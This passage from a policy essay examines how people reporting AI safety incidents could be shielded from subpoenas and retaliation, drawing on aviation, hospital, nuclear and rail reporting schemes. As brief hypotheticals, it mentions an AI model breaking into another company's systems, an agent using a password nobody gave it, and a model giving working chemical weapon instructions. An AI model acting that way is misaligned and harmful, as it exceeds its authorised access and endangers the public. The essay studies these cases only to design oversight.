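A judge applying the balancing test might well have protected such an email, because it would be little help in showing whether Musk was funding the group, and OpenAI could learn that by asking about money. But a small non-profit has to pay a lawyer to make that argument, and OpenAI can afford many more subpoenas than The Midas Project can afford to fight. An intermediary for AI reports would need money for lawyers, and would do well to delete names once it no longer needs them. It would have to delete them before a subpoena arrives, because destroying evidence afterwards can be illegal.

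### The government's subpoenas in 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent its own demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October 2026. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). The demands covered documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material and privacy policies.

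Curi's account does not mention employees' names or internal complaints. But a request for documents about a security incident would normally cover an engineer's report of it, which could disclose the engineer's name unless the FTC agreed to a redaction. The companies may also have reasons to leave names in, for example to show that they took a particular engineer's warning seriously.

On 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. An executive who testifies can be asked who gave the first warning, and redacting the reporter's name from documents doesn't protect it if the executive knows it. Compliance teams therefore have good reason to tell executives what a report says but not who wrote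 it.

The FTC also plans to send demands to outside AI organisations. If these include groups that evaluate models or advise worried employees, the demands could soon test those groups' promises of confidentiality.

California had acted first. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September as part of the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Duball says it seeks more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. That description doesn't show whether the subpoena covers reporters' names.

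More demands are likely to follow. By 30 September, OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations that its models had affected. Any of them could sue and ask who inside the company had foreseen the problem.

An investigator may want a reporter's name for a friendlier reason than Arco or CrossFit had. An engineer who warned her company before an attack would be a valuable witness for the state. But if she testified, her employer would learn her name too. The state could first ask whether she is willing to testify. If she is not, it could use her report only to find other evidence.

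### What officials may do with a report

SB 53 exempts Lena's report to the Attorney General from the California Public Records Act. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, the exemption also covers reports of critical safety incidents sent to the state's emergency office. The exemption doesn't mention reports by other employees, such as the colleague in marketing, but an older exemption for complaints to the Attorney General probably covers those.

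This exemption does not protect her name in a lawsuit. The Public Records Act does not change the rules of evidence, so the families could still subpoena the report, and the state would have to rely on Section 1041 or a similar privilege to withhold her name.

Officials may also pass her report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The list does not include the risk to the reporter, and this part of the law does not require officials to remove her name first.

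Each transfer of the report gives more people a chance to reveal Lena's name. If the Attorney General sent it to a committee of the legislature, the records exemption would not prevent a member from reading it aloud at a hearing. A report sent to a federal agency comes under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions for personal privacy and confidential sources, so officials would probably black out her name before releasing anything.

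Lena can reduce the risk by keeping her name out of the report and giving it to the Attorney General's staff separately, for instance by telephone. The staff could then ask her questions, and anyone who later received the report would have to ask the staff for her name.

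## Do the reporting schemes of aviation, medicine and nuclear power fit better?

Lena's name is at risk for as long as anyone keeps a record of it. NASA, the US space agency, runs an aviation reporting scheme that largely avoids this problem by returning the reporter's name instead of keeping it.

The scheme grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. The crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles airport, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), the scheme's newsletter, recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the information on to TWA's pilots.

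The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted pilots everywhere to learn from such near misses. But it also fines pilots and suspends their licences, and it recognised that this would stop them from trusting it with their mistakes, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, a pilots' association. The FAA therefore paid NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

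### One pilot's report

Suppose Ravi, an airline pilot, mishears a controller and descends to 4,000 feet when he should have stopped at 5,000. Nobody is hurt. That evening he spends half an hour filling in NASA's form. His name and contact details go in a section at the top called the identification strip. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. Two analysts read the report within five working days.
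2. If they see a hazard, such as a misleading chart, they can send a warning without Ravi's name to an organisation able to fix it.
3. An analyst may telephone Ravi to clear up anything he left vague.
4. NASA removes the details that could identify him and returns the strip to him as a receipt.
5. The edited report may go into a public database. NASA destroys the original.

In 2018 AOPA put the share of reports that reach the public database at about 7%.

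Ravi's report starts out confidential and becomes anonymous. NASA can ask him questions for as long as it needs to, but afterwards it has no name to leak or give to a court. An editor, by contrast, may keep Tomas's name for years.

NASA does not let its analysts hold jobs at the FAA or an airline. It can still find experts because many retired pilots and controllers are willing to do the work. The AI industry is probably too young to have many retired experts, so an AI scheme with the same rule might struggle to recruit analysts.

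### What the pilot gains

Ravi also gets two kinds of immunity. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, promises that the agency will not use his report against him. The FAA may still learn about the descent from radar and find that he broke a rule. But it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

- He broke the rule by accident.
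- The event did not involve a crime or an aircraft accident, or show that he is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- He sent his report within 10 days.

AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007) gives NASA's names for the two protections, "use immunity" and "transactional immunity". A person can file as many reports as they like, but there is a limit on how often they can escape a penalty.

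To escape the penalty, Ravi has to prove that he reported in time, which he can do with his receipt. So immunity still protects him if the FAA learns who he is and anonymity no longer can. But the FAA's promise does not bind his airline, which could still discipline him.

NASA does not protect the name or licence of someone who reports a crime or an accident they were involved in. If Ravi had hit another aircraft, NASA would have sent his report, with his name, to the FAA and the federal accident investigators. NASA sends reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department.

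The scheme would therefore suit an AI engineer who left a safety monitor switched off overnight, if nothing went wrong. It would be riskier for an engineer whose mistake let a model break into another company's systems, because a similar AI scheme might class that as an accident or even a crime.

### Fifty years of reports

NASA's aviation safety reporting system usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. In 2021 the FAA stated that the system had never had a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA has an interest in saying so, because it pays for the system and wants pilots to trust it, but the system's design makes the statement plausible. NASA removes the names from reports once its analysts have finished with them, so a hacker who got into its files would find names only on the reports still being processed.

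Most of these reports reach NASA through an airline's own reporting system, so the employer has them first. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, projected about 126,000 aviation reports that year, with airlines forwarding about 107,000 of them, or roughly 85%. The other 19,000 or so are a better guide to how many people use NASA to avoid going through their employer.

It is harder to tell how many lives the system has saved because, as NASA acknowledges, nobody can count the accidents that didn't happen. Some of the changes are easy to see. For example, after a warning about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

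But NASA can't order anyone to fix a reported hazard. If it received Lena's report about the nerve agent, it could send a warning to her company, where her manager has already dismissed the result as a fluke.

NASA uses an outside contractor to take reports of concerns about NASA's own projects. Nobody else sees the original report, and the contractor returns or destroys the reporter's details once it has no more questions. An AI company could use the same arrangement for the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, instead of having its own lawyers run it.

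### A duty to report

If Ravi flew for a European airline, he might be required to report. Regulation 376/2014 (European Union, 2014) requires pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and several other groups to report, within 72 hours, events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. The airline then has 72 hours to tell the authorities. Staff can report other events through a voluntary channel.

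In return, the European Union forbids Ravi's employer to penalise him for what he reported. It also bars the authorities from acting on an unintentional breach that they know about only from his report, although national criminal law can override this. The protection ends if he broke the rules deliberately or seriously disregarded an obvious risk.

The regulation also protects contractors and people mentioned in a report. A similar AI law would cover Omar, and it would cover Lena's manager unless ignoring the nerve agent result counted as serious disregard for an obvious risk.

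Ravi's name is less secret than if he had reported to NASA, because designated people at his own airline handle the report. They may share his name with colleagues only when an investigation absolutely requires it, and national databases must never contain it.

However, a legal duty to report can keep a report from looking disloyal. Four people saw Lena's result. If the law required all four to report it within 72 hours, her manager could expect four reports, and hers would not single her out. This might protect her better than removing her name, which would still leave four suspects. It would fail if the other three kept quiet, but they would be breaking the law by doing so.

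### Two crashes and a question of privilege

Many US airlines run their own reporting programmes, and the FAA and a pilots' union help review the reports. After a crash, the victims' lawyers may want to see those reports.

In December 1995 an American Airlines flight crashed near Cali in Colombia, killing 159 people. The families' lawyers asked for 23 documents connected with American's reporting programme. Judge Marcus (1997), in *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*, gave the documents a qualified privilege. He accepted that pilots would be less frank if lawyers could use their reports in court, even with the names removed and the documents under seal. He also thought the courts would lose little, because without the programme most incidents would never have been written down. The families could still get a document by showing that they had a substantial need for it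 and that doing without it would cause undue hardship.

The lawyers warned that an airline could route every warning through its programme, and then nobody could prove that the airline had known about a danger. Marcus called this a legitimate concern but presumed that serious errors would leave traces elsewhere, for example in air traffic control records.

A federal court in Kentucky took the opposite view in 2008, after a Comair flight crashed at Lexington. According to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), Congress had restricted the release of such reports to the general public, but FAA rules allowed disclosure under a court order. The court held that letting the victims' lawyers read them under a confidentiality order was not a release to the public. It did not follow the Cali decision, which predated those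 rules.

Comair had predicted that its programme would "wither and die" without a privilege. The court told it to take that argument to the FAA or Congress.

Airline reporting overall does not seem to have declined sharply. The reports that airlines now forward to NASA each year include some from programmes like Comair's. Perhaps pilots rarely think about lawsuits when they report a wrong altitude, or perhaps they value leniency from the FAA more than secrecy in court. Either way, the prediction was too pessimistic, so we should be cautious about similar predictions for AI.

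### The privilege that Congress gave to hospitals

Hospitals already had the kind of legal privilege Comair wanted. Congress created it in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 for reports to a "patient safety organisation", an outside body that collects reports of medical errors and looks for patterns.

Suppose a nurse named Grace gives a patient ten times the correct dose because two vials look alike. She records the dose in the patient's chart and writes a separate account of the mix-up, which her hospital sends to a patient safety organisation. The patient's family can demand the chart because the privilege doesn't cover original records, and sending a copy to the organisation doesn't change that. But the family can't normally get Grace's account or use it in court. The body that licenses nurses can't use it to discipline her either.

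There are exceptions. A judge can release the account for a criminal trial, but only after reading it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and has no reasonable substitute. The account can also be disclosed if every health care provider it identifies agrees, or if Grace needs it to prove retaliation.

The act protects Grace's job as well as what she reports. The hospital may not fire her or deny her a promotion for reporting in good faith, and she can sue to get her job back and receive back pay. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses a report that identifies people can be fined up to $10,000 each time.

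The act also requires a patient safety organisation to have contracts with more than one health care provider and to disclose its financial ties to them. Competing hospitals can therefore share an intermediary that none of them controls, and AI companies could do the same.

If AI reports had a similar privilege, the families of the railway station victims could obtain the log of Lena's test but not her report. They could prove that the model gave the dangerous answer, but might be unable to prove that anyone had warned the company. The lawyers in the Cali case raised this problem, and the hospital law makes it worse by covering even the fact that somebody made a report. A law for AI could protect the reporter's name and analysis but let a court learn whether and when the company received a warning.

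Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. But pilots kept reporting without a firm privilege, and their behavior is stronger evidence than survey answers.

### Nuclear companies that inspect one another

A 1979 accident in the US nuclear industry followed the same pattern as the TWA crash. A valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the operators there had misread it in a similar way without serious damage, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island.

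The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include specialists on loan from other nuclear companies, regularly inspect each plant and give its managers a confidential report and a rating. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs, and the chief executives of the other companies may hear about it.

INPO's plant inspections are almost literally peer review, but the plant's managers meet the inspectors and know their names. INPO instead keeps the findings from the public, so that staff will be open with the inspectors.

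That secrecy led to *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). INPO also wrote reports on safety events and gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, on condition that it did not publish them. A group critical of nuclear power requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled by seven votes to four that the regulator could withhold them. The court held that commercial information a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company would not normally make it public.

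The group feared that regulators would let companies volunteer information just to keep it secret. The majority answered that the act did not require an agency to collect information in the way that would make the most of it public. At the time, information that an agency had demanded got weaker protection than information given voluntarily, but in 2019 the Supreme Court relaxed the test for withholding demanded information.

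An AI company that voluntarily gave a test result to a federal institute could probably rely on the same exemption. The exemption would keep the result from journalists and rivals who filed a request, but a court could still order the company to produce it.

Nuclear companies also had less to fear from one another than AI companies do. Most of them traditionally sold electricity in separate regions, so an inspector from one company who learned how another trained its operators could not use this to win the other's customers. An inspector from a rival AI company who learned about the laboratory videos could help that company copy Lena's model.

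### Trains and buildings

Two smaller British schemes come closer to what an editor does. CIRAS, a confidential reporting service for rail workers, began in Scotland in 1996 and went national after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. If a track worker reports that another company's shifts are dangerously long, CIRAS staff write a version that should not identify the worker and send it to the company responsible. The company replies to CIRAS, which passes the answer back to the worker.

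Like an editor, CIRAS knows the reporter's name, removes it and carries messages in both directions. Unlike an editor, it leaves the decision to the company, which chooses whether to change its shifts, just as Lena's company would choose whether to delay its model.

CROSS has collected reports on the safety of buildings since 2005. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a competitor's design, for example, can report it in confidence. Staff remove the names of the people, firms and buildings, a panel of volunteer experts comments on what remains, and CROSS publishes the report with the comments. As in double-anonymous review, the experts do not know whose report they are judging.

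CROSS can remove so much identifying detail because many buildings share the same materials and methods. A warning that a certain kind of bracket cracks in cold weather is useful even if nobody knows which bracket cracked. Some AI problems are similar, such as a jailbreak that works on many models. Lena's result concerns one unreleased model, so a warning that left out the model would lose most of its value.

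NASA also runs a scheme for American railways, and it shows the risk of letting employers stay out. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined, and that some left because they thought the scheme was ineffective.

### The four questions again

| Scheme | Who knows the name? | Who must not learn it? | What could that person do with it? | Who owns the information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
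| Journal review | The editor | The author | Bear a grudge | The author |
| ASRS | NASA, until it returns the strip | The FAA | Fine the pilot or suspend a licence | Usually the pilot, who describes their own flight |
| EU aviation rules | Designated staff, often at the employer | Managers who don't need it to investigate | Discipline the reporter | Often the employer |
| US patient safety law | The patient safety organisation, and often the hospital | Patients' lawyers and licensing bodies | Sue or discipline the nurse or doctor | The hospital |
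| INPO | The plant's managers know the inspectors | Nobody. The findings are secret, not the names | Does not apply | The plant's owner, who lets the inspectors in |
| CIRAS | CIRAS staff | The company that gets the report | Discipline the worker or drop a contractor | Often the company |
| CROSS | A few CROSS staff | The expert panel and readers | Withhold work, or sue | Often a client or another firm |

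On the third question, all the schemes that hide a name, except journal review, are designed for reporters whose careers or finances somebody could harm. Lena is in that position, so their protections are more relevant to her than those an editor offers.

On the fourth point, ASRS has an advantage that an AI reporting scheme could not easily copy. Ravi mostly describes his own actions, whereas Lena's result belongs to her company. An airline also gains little from learning that a rival's pilot descended too early.

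### What AI proposals take from aviation

According to Wei and Heim, people who want a voluntary reporting system for AI often point to the FAA's programmes, although a US government advisory committee preferred the Food and Drug Administration's model. In *Beyond Training*, a paper about monitoring how people use AI models after training, Ansari (2026) also looks to aviation reporting for lessons.

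Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries. They describe ASRS as the gold standard for voluntary reporting but doubt that it would transfer to AI. Aviation incidents stay within one industry, whereas general-purpose AI can cause harm anywhere. AI companies compete in ways that discourage sharing. Unions help run some of the airline programmes, but AI workers have almost none. European aviation law requires employers to consult staff representatives before writing their internal rules on blame, and a similar requirement might partly substitute for unions in AI.

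They also warn against using one system both to teach lessons and to punish wrongdoing, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to somebody who might fine them. Ravi reports his own mistake so that other pilots can learn from it, whereas Lena reports her manager's decision to get it overruled. A scheme modelled on ASRS would help to teach lessons, but Lena would still need a regulator or a board with the power to stop the release.

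### Too few companies

NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air-taxi pilots in February 2026. If it removes Ravi's name and airline from his report, thousands of pilots could have written it. There are so few frontier developers that removing the same details from Lena's report would protect her identity much less.

An AI scheme could admit the many companies that build products on other firms' models. That would help someone who reports a common fault in AI agents, but not Lena, because her model is unreleased. INPO's members are few and know a good deal about one another's failings, so INPO relies instead on keeping the findings inside the group. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is similar but lacks INPO's inspections.

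### No agreed definition of an incident

Definitions of an AI incident vary, and a vague one can help a company hide problems. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers exploited unclear rules about which documents they had to give the US road safety regulator. The manufacturers denied that defects existed or that the problems affected safety, and one later recalled its cars for the faults the regulator had identified.

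A voluntary scheme can work without a precise definition of an incident. NASA accepts reports of near misses and of hazards that have not yet caused trouble, so it would not matter whether Lena's test result counted as an incident.

A legal duty to report needs clearer limits. For aviation, the European Commission had to list the kinds of events that people must report, with a simpler list for less complex aircraft. An AI list might include "an agent used a password that nobody gave it" and "a model gave working instructions for a chemical weapon". It would miss new kinds of failure, so it would need frequent updates and a separate channel for voluntary reports.

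*Beyond Predictable Paths* raises a related difficulty: to understand what an AI agent did, investigators may need its messages, its memory and a record of every tool it used. Ravi can describe his descent in half an hour without attaching anything. An engineer who attached all those records would probably reveal the company and perhaps the team, so an intermediary would have to study them privately and pass on only its conclusions.

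### Findings that could help an attacker

NASA can publish Ravi's mistake because nobody can use it to hurt people, but a public database of prompts that make models explain nerve agents would help terrorists.

But people can report a danger without publishing it. Most reports to NASA never reach the public database, and its urgent warnings go to organisations that can fix the problem. INPO shares its findings only with the industry and the regulator. An AI intermediary could tell every frontier developer to test its models for a particular weakness, give the prompts that expose it only to developers that needed them, and tell the public nothing until the developers had fixed it.

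This secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking whether the intermediary had judged a finding correctly or whether a company had fixed the problem. In the nuclear industry, a regulator with its own inspectors can check, but most AI companies have no comparable regulator.

### Nobody to grant immunity

The FAA can offer Ravi immunity in return for a report because it issues his licence and could take it away. No agency licenses AI engineers, so none can make Lena the same offer, and the punishment she fears would come from her employer.

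Congress or a state could ban that punishment, as the hospital act does for Grace. SB 53 already bans it for some AI workers, and a new law could drop its 50-person threshold for anyone who reports to an approved intermediary.

Companies could also promise immunity by contract, without a new law. A railway that joins NASA's scheme signs an agreement with the federal rail regulator that protects workers from both discipline and fines when they report. The scheme has struggled because so few railways have signed. AI has few companies, so half a dozen signatures could cover most of the people who test frontier models, and a company that refused would have to explain why to its own staff.
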